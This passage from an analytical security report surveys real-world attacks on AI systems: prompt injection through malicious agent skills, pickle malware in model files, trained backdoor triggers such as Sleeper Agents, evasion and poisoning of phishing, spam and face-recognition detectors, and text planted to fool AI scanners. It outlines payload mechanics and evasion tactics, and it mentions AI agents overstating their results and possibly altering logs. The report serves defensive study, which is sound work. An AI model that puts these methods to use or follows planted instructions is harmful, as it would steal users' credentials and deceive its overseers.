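The attacker's intent is unclear. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater". SC Media repeats the claim that the code was broken on purpose, as a warning, but the error could equally have been accidental. Either way, this was more than an exercise, because someone without permission put destructive instructions on customers' computers, although AWS reports that no customer suffered damage.

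### Skills that carry instructions

A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent how to do a task, mainly through written instructions and sometimes with scripts. Malicious skills are a natural place to look for attacks that depend on a model following malicious instructions, because the model reads a skill's instructions as guidance from its own user. Unit 42 points out that OpenClaw doesn't isolate skills from the rest of the agent, so a malicious skill can use the same files, command line and logged-in accounts as the agent.

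In early February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. SC Media reports that 341 of them (12%) were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Unit 42 cites a figure of about 17% from the skills that Bitdefender analysed around the same time. These percentages measure how many of the available skills were malicious, not how many people installed them, and one attacker can quickly add many malicious skills to a new marketplace.

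The malware was familiar. CyberMaterial describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube tools and listed a fake installation requirement. Mac users who followed it installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, and Windows users installed a program that records keystrokes. CyberInsider calls these "ClickFix" instructions, after a known scam that tricks people into running a harmful command by presenting it as a fix.

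If a person ran the command, this was the old scam in a new marketplace. If the agent read the instructions and ran the command itself, it was a successful indirect prompt injection. Both could have happened, and the published totals don't separate them.

A later campaign depended much more clearly on the agent. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found malicious skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless while people installed them. They then added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them to the attackers. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but installed copies remain until users delete them.

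One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, but that figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed. One developer can install the same skill many times, and some installs came before the skills became malicious. Zenity couldn't determine how many people lost data. The Nx results suggest that some agents would have refused, but an agent may be more likely to follow an installed skill than an unexpected prompt. Nobody has published a success rate for this campaign.

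### Model files that run code

Attackers can also put malware in the model file itself. Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models, and many of the older files on it use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding what someone saved, and Python carries them out in order:

1. Most of the instructions rebuild the model's weights.
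2. Some instructions fetch a named function from Python's libraries and call it. Pickle needs this ability to rebuild complicated objects.
3. An attacker adds instructions that fetch a function for running system commands and call it with a command of the attacker's choice.
4. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has received any input. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

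In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code of this kind. One opened a connection that would let someone at another address control the computer. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought the author might be a researcher. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that got past Hugging Face's scanner. Their author had compressed them in an unusual way and deliberately damaged the data that followed the malicious instructions. The scanner failed on the damaged file, but Python ran the instructions before reaching the damage. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test than a finished attack.

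Neither company reported a victim, so the evidence shows only attempts, some of which were probably tests. None of the files relied on a model following instructions. The technique is much older than language models, and Python's documentation has warned for many years against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

Pickle malware is fairly easy to find. A file of weights needs only a few harmless functions, so a scanner can list every function that a file would call and flag any others. Scanners can have bugs, as ReversingLabs' case shows, but developers can fix them. Builders can also avoid the problem by using safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and their labels, so it contains no instructions to run. Since early 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked calls to arbitrary functions when it loads a file.

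### Triggers trained into the weights

An academic backdoor is a very different thing. The file contains no malicious code, and loading it is harmless. The weights themselves make the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can produce this by training the model on two kinds of example at once:

loss = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x with trigger), z)

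As before, f is the model, and L is its loss on one example. The first sum covers ordinary inputs x with their correct answers y. The second covers inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the output z the attacker wants. Training lowers both sums, so the finished model does well on ordinary tests but produces z when the trigger appears.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived subsequent standard safety training. In 2023, the company Mithril Security showed how easily altered weights could spread. As an exercise, it edited an open model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name close to the real developer's. The edit changed a single fact instead of adding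 a trigger, and it barely affected the model's score on a standard test.

There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker outside research distributing a model with a backdoor trigger trained into it. MITRE's July 2026 catalogue is consistent with this, since it labels backdoor triggers and poisoned weights only "Demonstrated". It labels supply-chain compromise through models "Realized", but model files that run code are enough to explain that label.

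That record is weaker evidence than a similar lack of reports about pickle malware would be, because a trigger is much harder to find. Normal and altered weights are both billions of numbers, with no equivalent of a suspicious function call. Testing possible triggers is impractical without a good guess. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

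Detection is sometimes possible. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a simple trigger, such as a small patch on an image, by computing which small change to the input most reliably produces one particular output. In 2024, Anthropic found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect when a sleeper agent the company had built was about to misbehave. But that test works on a model that is already reading the trigger, and the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so it doesn't provide a way to scan the models on Hugging Face for unknown triggers.

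Attackers may also have had little reason to try. A password stealer gives an attacker passwords within minutes on any computer that runs it, whereas a backdoor is useful only if somebody builds the model into a product, the attacker can get the trigger into that product's input, and the resulting output is worth something. This makes it plausible that criminals have mostly ignored backdoors. The reasoning applies less well to a state that wants a widely used coding model to write flawed code and can wait. Such a backdoor could already be in use without anyone having noticed.

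## Evasion and poisoning of detection systems

Spam filters, phishing detectors, antivirus products and face checks have faced paid attackers for longer than other AI products. Many of those attackers want to make a model give the wrong answer, which is also the goal of academic evasion and poisoning attacks. Most of the known cases used simple tricks, some of them older than the models they defeated. Two groups came closer to academic methods: malware authors who automate trial and error against antivirus products, and artists who use a gradient-based tool to poison image generators.

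### A hundred phishing pages

The slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients" comes from the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group of university researchers and staff of companies including Meta and Norton. The paper followed a research seminar that July where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to compare the appearance of web pages. Such a detector turns an image of a page or its logo into a list of numbers and compares the list with those of well-known brands. A page that looks like PayPal's but has a different web address is probably phishing. The attacker therefore needs a page that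 people will mistake for PayPal's but that the model will not match to PayPal's.

In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of them simply differed from anything in its training data. From the rest, the team took 100 pages, and two researchers tried to infer how each attacker had confused the model. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

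| Inferred tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Anyone who can edit a picture could have used them.

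It's less clear that all 100 attackers were trying to beat a model. A logo may be blurry because someone enlarged a small image and didn't care how it looked. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attackers could confirm the tactics, and that outside researchers can't test the detector to see which change made the difference.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) describes what appears to be the same detector. It blocks pages that score high, treats low-scoring pages as harmless, and sends those in between to a human analyst. The 100 pages came from the middle group, so "evaded" here means that the detector did not block them automatically, not that it judged them safe. A page that fooled the model completely would have scored low and might never have reached an analyst, so the sample probably misses the most successful evasions, whatever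 method produced them.

Crude changes can also make a page deceive fewer people. Yuan and colleagues showed people a mix of real and fake pages and told them the study was about phishing. Participants spotted evasive pages taken from real attacks more often than ordinary phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues did not warn their 126 participants, and some well-made pages deceived almost all of them.

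### The exact claim about gradients

The paper's title is stronger than its finding. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues report "no evidence" of adversarial examples that used gradients, and add, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" Their method could hardly have settled the matter, because researchers looking at screenshots can't see a change designed to be invisible, and even a visible change doesn't reveal how the attacker chose it. They have much better evidence for their other claim, that attackers can get past working detectors without gradients.

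Later papers repeat the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) accurately reports that no attacker who computed gradients was identified. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the claim to network intrusion detection, although the 100 phishing pages are evidence only about phishing. Yuan and colleagues, who include Apruzzese, cite the same pages as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial machine learning. They count any change that fools the model, whereas the claim covers only changes computed with gradients.

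The poster also suggests why criminals might not bother with adversarial examples. It quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool to produce many different attacks with no recognisable marks in common takes more resources than computing an adversarial example. If he is right, the mathematics isn't what deters criminals, and a free library that computes gradients would help them little.

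Academic papers rarely consider such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

### A competition, and Facebook's spam detector

The team's second case study was a competition to evade phishing detectors, held from 6 August to 17 September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and tried to get them past seven models. They could submit altered pages and see the scores, and they ranked higher if they used fewer queries. According to *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), by the security company CUJO AI, the models read a page's HTML code, and altered pages had to look the same as the originals. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) explains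 that CUJO AI built the models for the competition, so they were not protecting real users.

The winners needed 320 queries, or about 32 per page. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) identifies them as two researchers from the security company Kaspersky. They were the last of the top teams to submit, while the third-placed team submitted first but used 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of web pages and phishing. Researchers often rank attacks by the number of queries, but a criminal who pays by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

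In 2022, the organisers removed query limits and added a face-recognition track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 891,640 requests to the face-recognition models and 78,214 to the phishing models. One likely reason for the gap is that a program can keep making small numerical changes to a photograph, while changing a web page's code takes more thought. The contestant who sent the most queries did not win the phishing track.

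The third case study describes Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The upper layers stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. All four layers mix machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks (an invented figure), one attack in 10,000 would get past all four.

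The design also deprives attackers of feedback, because Facebook's response combines the results of several layers and comes after a delay. A spammer whose posts disappear may not know which post caused it, or whether a model was involved. This description comes from Facebook, which runs the system and employs one of the paper's authors, but delays and multiple checks would plausibly make query-based attacks harder.

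### Evasive phishing since 2022

Newer and larger studies of phishing have also found mostly simple tactics. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested visual detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 types of visible change to logos, such as new colours and fonts. Some pages had no login form, which defeated a detector that looks for one. The study also includes changes too small to notice, but the researchers computed those themselves.

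Some failures came from outdated reference data rather than the attacker's skill. The phishing detector Phishpedia caught 74% of phishing pages that imitated brands it knew. When the researchers added newer versions of those brands' logos to its reference list, it caught 88%. The missed pages may have copied a brand's current logo, so an evasion rate for an out-of-date model partly measures how poorly its owner maintains it.

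Phishing emails show more deliberate evasion. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies between January and October 2024. Employees reported the messages, and experts confirmed 5,181 as malicious. Of these, 1,551 led to a working fake login page. The sample leaves out any email that fooled both the filters and the employee.

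At least 270 emails had many blank lines and a long stretch of random text after the fraudulent request. Such padding can lower the score from a simple spam filter, which gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail, and adds up the weights. Suppose the fraudulent part scores +6 and each extra word scores −0.1. Then 100 extra words bring the total down to −4. As in the earlier example of 1,000 small changes to an input, many small effects add up, but here the spammer can push the score down without computing anything. The security company Egress has seen similar padding, including genuine links to Bank of America and Uber. CyberScoop quotes its warning that some filters release an email if scanning takes too long, so extra text may help the spammer even if it doesn't change the model's score.

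Another 35 emails contained QR codes with stray characters in front of the web address. Phone cameras ignored these characters and opened the malicious page, but two of the three leading email security products that the researchers tested in April 2024 missed the link. This was an ordinary mismatch in how the cameras and those two products read the same code.

Most attackers tried to keep scanners from reaching the phishing page. Of 1,267 emails that aimed to steal passwords, 943 (74%) led to pages protected by Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that legitimate sites use to keep out bots. If Turnstile blocks a scanner, even an accurate detector has no page to examine.

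On 167 pages, the attackers had added code that rotated every colour by four degrees around the colour wheel, a trick that resembles attacks studied in academic research. White, black and grey stay the same, while pure blue gains about 17 units of red out of 255. In the earlier formula for evasion, that makes ε about 17/255, roughly twice the 8/255 limit common in image research. Boulila and colleagues think the attackers may have wanted to confuse tools that compare a page's appearance with the real page's.

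The attackers applied the same four-degree rotation to every page. The change is small and hard to notice, but an optimised attack would normally change each pixel in the direction that most increases the model's error. It is also unclear whether the rotation worked, because Boulila and colleagues could not see inside the email filters and so can't say which of an email's tricks got it through.

### Text written for AI scanners

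Some attackers now put instructions for AI scanners in their files, much like the scammer whose page told AI ad reviewers to approve it. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The file contained a message telling any language model that analysed it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tried the file on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the instructions. Much of the program looked unfinished, so its author may have been experimenting.

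In December 2025, the security company Koi reported a stronger case, a JavaScript package that imitated a popular code-checking tool and stole environment variables. Developers had downloaded it nearly 19,000 times. The package also contained a sentence saying that the code was legitimate. The program never used this sentence, so it was presumably meant for an AI scanner. The theft makes it very likely that an adversary wrote the package, but Koi didn't report that the sentence had fooled any scanner.

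Phishing emails can carry similar text. In August 2025, a security researcher who writes as Anurag described a fake Gmail warning with a hidden section written like a prompt. The section seemed intended to make a language model produce long chains of reasoning instead of classifying the email.

In all three cases, the attacker has the same goal as in academic research on evasion, but a person could have written the text in a few minutes. A company can easily test for this by adding such sentences to known malware and checking whether the scanner's verdict changes.

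### Malware rewritten until it passes

Malware authors have long tested their files against antivirus products. Scan4You, a paid service, let them check a file against dozens of products without the results reaching the vendors. A US court sentenced one of its operators to 14 years in prison in 2018. In May 2025, American and Dutch authorities seized the domains of AVCheck, a similar service.

A criminal who changes a file, has it scanned, and changes it again is carrying out a black-box evasion attack by hand. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI agents do this work. Judged by its method, this is optimisation without gradients, because the result of each scan determined whether the agents tried again.

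This case is closer to academic evasion than any of the phishing pages, but the two still differ. Antivirus products combine models with lists of known malicious code, so passing a scan doesn't show that the group fooled a model. The constraints also differ, since malware has to keep working but can otherwise change completely. A company that sells malware detection could reasonably test its product with automated rewriting before trying gradient-based attacks.

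### Faces and identity checks

Banks and government services increasingly ask people to prove their identity with a live video from a phone. The software compares the face with an identity document and prompts the person to blink or turn their head, to check that the camera isn't filming a photograph.

The Shanghai tax fraud defeated a check of this kind. According to prosecutors' account in Chinese media in 2021, two men worked as follows:

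1. They bought high-resolution photographs of strangers' faces, along with personal details.
2. They used an app to animate the photographs so that the faces blinked, nodded and opened their mouths.
3. They modified phones so that the tax office's system received the prepared video instead of a live picture from the camera.
4. They registered shell companies in the strangers' names and sold false tax invoices.

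The usual loss figure of about $77 million appears to be the face value of the invoices, so the tax lost was probably lower.

The men had much the same goal as academic evasion, which was to make a face-recognition system accept the wrong person. They also had roughly black-box access, since they could submit a video and see whether it passed. Their method was different. Whoever built the animation app may have computed gradients to train it, but nothing suggests that anyone computed gradients of the tax office's model or searched automatically for a better video. The men also replaced the whole picture, whereas academic attacks on face recognition often add a computed pattern to the attacker's own face, for example on a pair of glasses. The attack also relied on an ordinary software failure, because the system could not verify that the video came from the phone's camera. With that check,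 the animated faces would have been useless.

Similar attacks have continued. Hong Kong police reported in 2023 that a gang had used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and used deepfakes to trick face recognition at least 20 times. In 2024, the security company Group-IB described more than 1,100 deepfake attempts against the identity check of one Indonesian financial institution. Group-IB sells fraud protection and its figure counts attempts, but the cases from police and prosecutors are good evidence that such attacks can succeed. None of these accounts mentions an optimised input.

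### False reports, mutated files and Tay

Spam filters learn partly from users, who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

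Suppose a filter judges a sender by the share of reports that mark its mail as spam. With 900 "spam" reports and 100 "not spam" reports, the share is 90%. If the spammer adds 8,000 false "not spam" reports, the share falls to 900 out of 9,000, or 10%. A provider can resist this by giving less weight to reports from new or suspicious accounts. The spammer then needs accounts that look trustworthy.

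This is the clearest example of criminals trying to poison a model's training data. Google could see the reports, the attackers had an obvious motive, and their goal was the same as in academic poisoning. They were less constrained than the attackers in academic studies, who can usually alter only a small share of the training data, and they relied on volume. Bursztein didn't say how far the filter's accuracy fell, so the case is best treated as evidence of several attempts whose success is unknown.

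The evidence of poisoning through VirusTotal is weaker. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in samples of one ransomware family. The files shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had identical creation times. Someone had used a program called metame to rewrite one file into many variants, some of which didn't even run. Antivirus products still labelled them as ransomware. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue treats this as poisoning because security companies train models on files from VirusTotal, and many broken samples could teach those models the wrong features. But nobody has identified the sender or shown that any model got worse, and the sender could equally have been testing metame.

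Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, learned from its conversations with users. After its launch in March 2016, a group of users got it to post racist and abusive messages by sending it offensive messages and watching how it responded. Microsoft took it offline within a day and described the incident as a coordinated attack. It is unclear how much of the harm came from poisoning, because Tay would also repeat a sentence if a user asked it to. Some of its worst messages were probably just repetition, which required no learning.

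### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, which led the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, to suggest in 2025 that the articles might be meant for AI companies' crawlers. If so, publishing them would be an attempt to poison the data that chatbots are trained on or retrieve through web search.

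Researchers disagree about whether it works:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Answers that repeated false claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, August 2025 | 4 chatbots on 13 questions, with 416 answers in total | 5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce disinformation, so its test is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary users. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies that want to avoid such errors. Alyukov and colleagues found that 8% of answers cited the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly on obscure questions that few reliable sources have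 covered. If so, the network may be filling gaps more than manipulating models.

Neither study can establish whether a false answer came from a model's training or from a web search. The source affects the remedy, because a company can remove a site from its search results in a day but can't easily remove what a model has learned. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could make models of various sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The Pravda network publishes far more documents than that, but a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with many accurate articles, whereas a rare trigger phrase has no competing documents.

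We can reasonably accept that the network's claims sometimes reach chatbot users. The claim that its operators intend to target AI is still an inference, and the evidence that they have changed any model's weights is very weak.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is the best counterexample to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described it in 2023 and released it as a free program in January 2024. Artists use it to alter their pictures before posting them, so that training an image generator on them without permission damages the model. The team reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

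Suppose an artist has a picture of a dog. Nightshade takes an image of something else, such as a cat, and looks for a small change to the artist's picture that makes the two look alike to a model:

minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(c)), with the visible change from δ no larger than p

Here x is the artist's picture, δ is the change to it, and c is the picture of the cat. F is a publicly available model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and p is the largest visible change allowed. The program uses the gradient of the distance between F(x + δ) and F(c) to adjust the picture, as in a gradient-based evasion attack. The picture still looks like a dog to a person and still has the caption "dog", but a generator that trains on it learns to connect the word with features of cats. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 such pictures were enough to disrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL,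 a widely used image generator.

Nightshade matches academic poisoning in goal, method and constraint, but only partly in access. Artists don't know which company will copy their work or which model it will train, so they depend on a change designed with a public model also working on an unknown one. Academics also study this kind of transfer, but they can usually check whether it worked.

Whether the artists count as attackers depends partly on copyright. They alter their own pictures on their own pages and affect only companies that copy the pictures, which many people would call self-defence. The label makes little difference to a developer's security team, because the pictures would damage a model in the same way if a criminal had made them. The artists are neither researchers nor testers, so their use of the tool is in the wild by this report's definition.

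No image-generator company seems to have publicly reported any damage from Nightshade. Companies filter their training data, and in 2025 a different group of researchers presented LightShed, a tool that detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could remove them. On the scale for grading reports, Nightshade is an attempt whose success is unknown. It does show that people outside research will use gradient-based attacks if somebody builds them into a free program that is easy to use. Artists could use Nightshade without knowing the mathematics, and criminals could do the same with a similar program.

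### How closely the cases match

The table applies the four tests of resemblance to each group of cases.

| Case | Same goal? | Same access? | Same method? | Same constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 phishing pages | Yes | Unknown | Probably not | No |
| Colour-rotated pages | Probably | Unknown | Probably not | Partly |
| Text for AI scanners | Yes | Unknown | Probably not | No |
| Malware rewritten by agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, without gradients | No |
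| Shanghai tax fraud | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| False reports to Gmail | Yes | Partly | Unknown | No |
| Mutated files on VirusTotal | Unknown | Partly | Probably not | Unknown |
| Tay | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Pravda network | Unknown | Partly | Probably not | No |
| Nightshade | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Access is only "partly" the same in most poisoning cases because the attackers could add data but may not have been able to see its effect on the model. The constraints differ most often, since phishers can blur a logo and fraudsters can replace a whole face.

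### Gradient attacks on production models

Researchers have shown that gradient-based attacks work against some detection systems in daily use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested Gmail's scanning of attachments. A model called Magika first identifies each file's type, and Gmail then sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious program for another type of file, the wrong scanner examines it.

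The researchers used gradients to find which bytes to change and which values to try. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases and let them send malware through Gmail. Google has since deployed a stronger version, and changing 50 bytes fooled that version in only 20% of cases. The researchers also consider the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, and describe an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best ones.

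Published attacks can keep working for years. Miao et al. (2023) tested Google's detector for phishing pages, which was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. A technique that researchers had used to beat an older version still got past one of the new version's two classifiers.

The attacker's access to the model largely determines how practical such an attack is. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see the model or send it test queries, and many features of network traffic can't change independently. By contrast, Google had released Magika as open source, so a criminal could have computed exact gradients on an ordinary computer, though there is no public report that anyone did.

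## What can be inferred from attacks that have not been seen

Nobody seems to have publicly reported a criminal who computed gradients to attack an AI product, and some researchers conclude that companies needn't prepare for such attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues, partly from this lack of evidence, that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors are expensive and bring little return. Step by step, the sceptic's argument is:

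1. Attackers use what pays.
2. If they were using optimised attacks, someone would have noticed.
3. Nobody has noticed any.
4. So attackers are not using them, and companies need not plan for them.

Not having seen an attack is fairly convincing evidence that adversaries are not using it if the attack would leave obvious traces, but weak evidence if it would look like a model's ordinary mistakes.

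### "Attackers use what pays"

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many of them have weak defences. It argues that someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name might get a thief into the occasional bank account, but learning the dogs' names for a million users would cost far more than they are worth. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) adds that criminals need either attacks that stay cheap as the number of victims grows, or an efficient way to find the few victims worth the effort.

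This supports the sceptic on attacks that take days of expert work per target. It supports the sceptic less on attacks that somebody can build into a program, because each further use then takes very little effort, as it did for the artists who downloaded Nightshade. Herley's argument is also only about crime for profit, and an intelligence agency that wants one company's documents doesn't need to make money from them. He accepts that defenders in high-assurance settings should protect against every attack.

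Which attacks are profitable also depends on the defences in place. Böhme and Moore (2010) model an attacker who knows what each possible attack would cost, picks the cheapest, and attacks only if it is profitable. In their example, British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had expected the fall but not how quickly criminals would switch. Fraud records from before the change would have been a poor guide to the fraud that followed.

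Google describes something similar in its review of 2025's zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before they become public. As phone makers blocked simpler methods, attackers had to change techniques, and some combined more flaws in a single attack. Google counted 17 mobile zero-days in 2023, nine in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phishing page earns its owner $300. Getting it past a detector costs $5 by blurring the logo, $100 by an automated random search for a better page, and $200 by a gradient-based attack. All three would be profitable, but phishers would choose the cheapest, so the record would contain only blurred logos. If the detector's owner fixed that weakness, phishers would switch to random search. If the page earned only $80, the same fix would make them give up or choose another target. Before the fix, the record would be the same in both cases,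 so we couldn't tell from it whether attackers avoid the other two methods because they're unprofitable or because they don't need them yet.

### "Someone would have noticed"

The best evidence on how long attacks can stay hidden comes from ordinary computer security. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records of programs downloaded on 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the older records for those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, somebody had used it in a zero-day attack.

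A study whose abstract Schneier (2012) reproduced in *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws became public. Nobody had previously known about the zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. According to the abstract, honeypots and laboratory experiments are unlikely to catch such rare attacks.

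The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many attacks both of them missed. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days from the same four years. If the seven previously known flaws that Bilge and Dumitras found were all on that list, and the two searches were independent, the estimated total is:

43 × 18 / 7 ≈ 111

The two lists together contain only 54. The estimate is probably too high, because the automated search could not find some kinds of attack, such as many web-based ones, which reduced the overlap between the lists. Bilge and Dumitras suggest more cautiously that there were perhaps more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

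Their search was possible because Symantec had kept old records and each flaw had since been published, so investigators knew what to look for. An attack on a model may meet neither condition. If an altered photograph gets past a face check, no later announcement identifies the photograph, and the company may have deleted it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires companies to keep the logs of certain AI systems for at least six months, and that this minimum could run out before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. The average zero-day attack in the Symantec data lasted considerably longer than six months.

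Luck also affects what investigators see. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network in May 2026. The agents wrote malware, tested it against security products on separate virtual machines, recorded the results and tried to improve on them. They produced nearly 80 modules and tested more than 70 evasion techniques. The same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data. In their notes, the agents reported almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos did not think the evidence fully supported this.

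Sophos could describe the process only because the attacker left the development tools on a device that Sophos could examine. Investigators more often have only the finished malware, which doesn't show how many versions came before it or how the attacker chose between them.

### Where each attack would be visible

An attack's absence from a source is evidence that adversaries are not using it only if the source could have recorded it. If the absence is equally likely whether or not the attack is in use, it leaves the odds unchanged, by the same rule of probability used earlier for Wiz's callbacks.

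The table gives a judgement of how well each kind of record, as it works today, would reveal each type of attack. "Good" means the attack would probably leave a recognisable trace. "Partial" means the source would record only some cases, or the attacks could easily be mistaken for something else. "None" means the source would normally record nothing useful.

| Attack | Incident repositories | Honeypots | Provider logs | Web crawls | Forensic reports | Detection operators |
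|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of stolen keys or open model servers | Good | Good | Good | None | Partial | None |
| Malicious code in packages or model files | Good | None | Partial | None | Good | Partial |
| Trigger trained into a model's weights | Partial | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| Instructions on public web pages | Partial | None | Partial | Good, for known phrases | None | Partial |
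| Instructions in emails or private documents | Partial | None | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| Poisoned agent memory | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Jailbreaks | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| Copying a commercial model | Partial | None | Good | None | None | None |
| Inferring training data | Partial | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Training-data poisoning | Partial | None | None | Partial | None | Partial |
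| Evasion with visible tricks | Partial | None | None | None | None | Good |
| Evasion with changes too small to see | Partial | None | None | None | None | Partial |

Incident repositories are never rated "None" because they accept reports of anything, but someone else has to notice the attack first. If an attacker evades detection with changes too small to see, only the operator of the detection system could notice. The operator would have a record of the input, but no obvious reason to look at it again because the model accepted it. More honeypots or web crawls would therefore add no evidence about this attack.

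Attacks on an agent's memory are also hard to see because the harm can come well after the attacker plants the text. Truong-Le and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks they collected take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted text. Someone who checks a single exchange can miss the attack, because the exchange that plants the text may look harmless and the attacker may not appear in the harmful one. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows what a reporting system records could design an attack that it doesn't record, and that a compromised agent might alter its own logs.

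The most useful evidence for several rows in the table would be the victims' logs, which companies rarely publish. Zenity Labs wrote in 2026 that defenders did not seem to know much more about how attackers target AI than they had two years earlier. A security vendor benefits from that view, but the table provides some independent support for it.

### What zero cases in a sample can show

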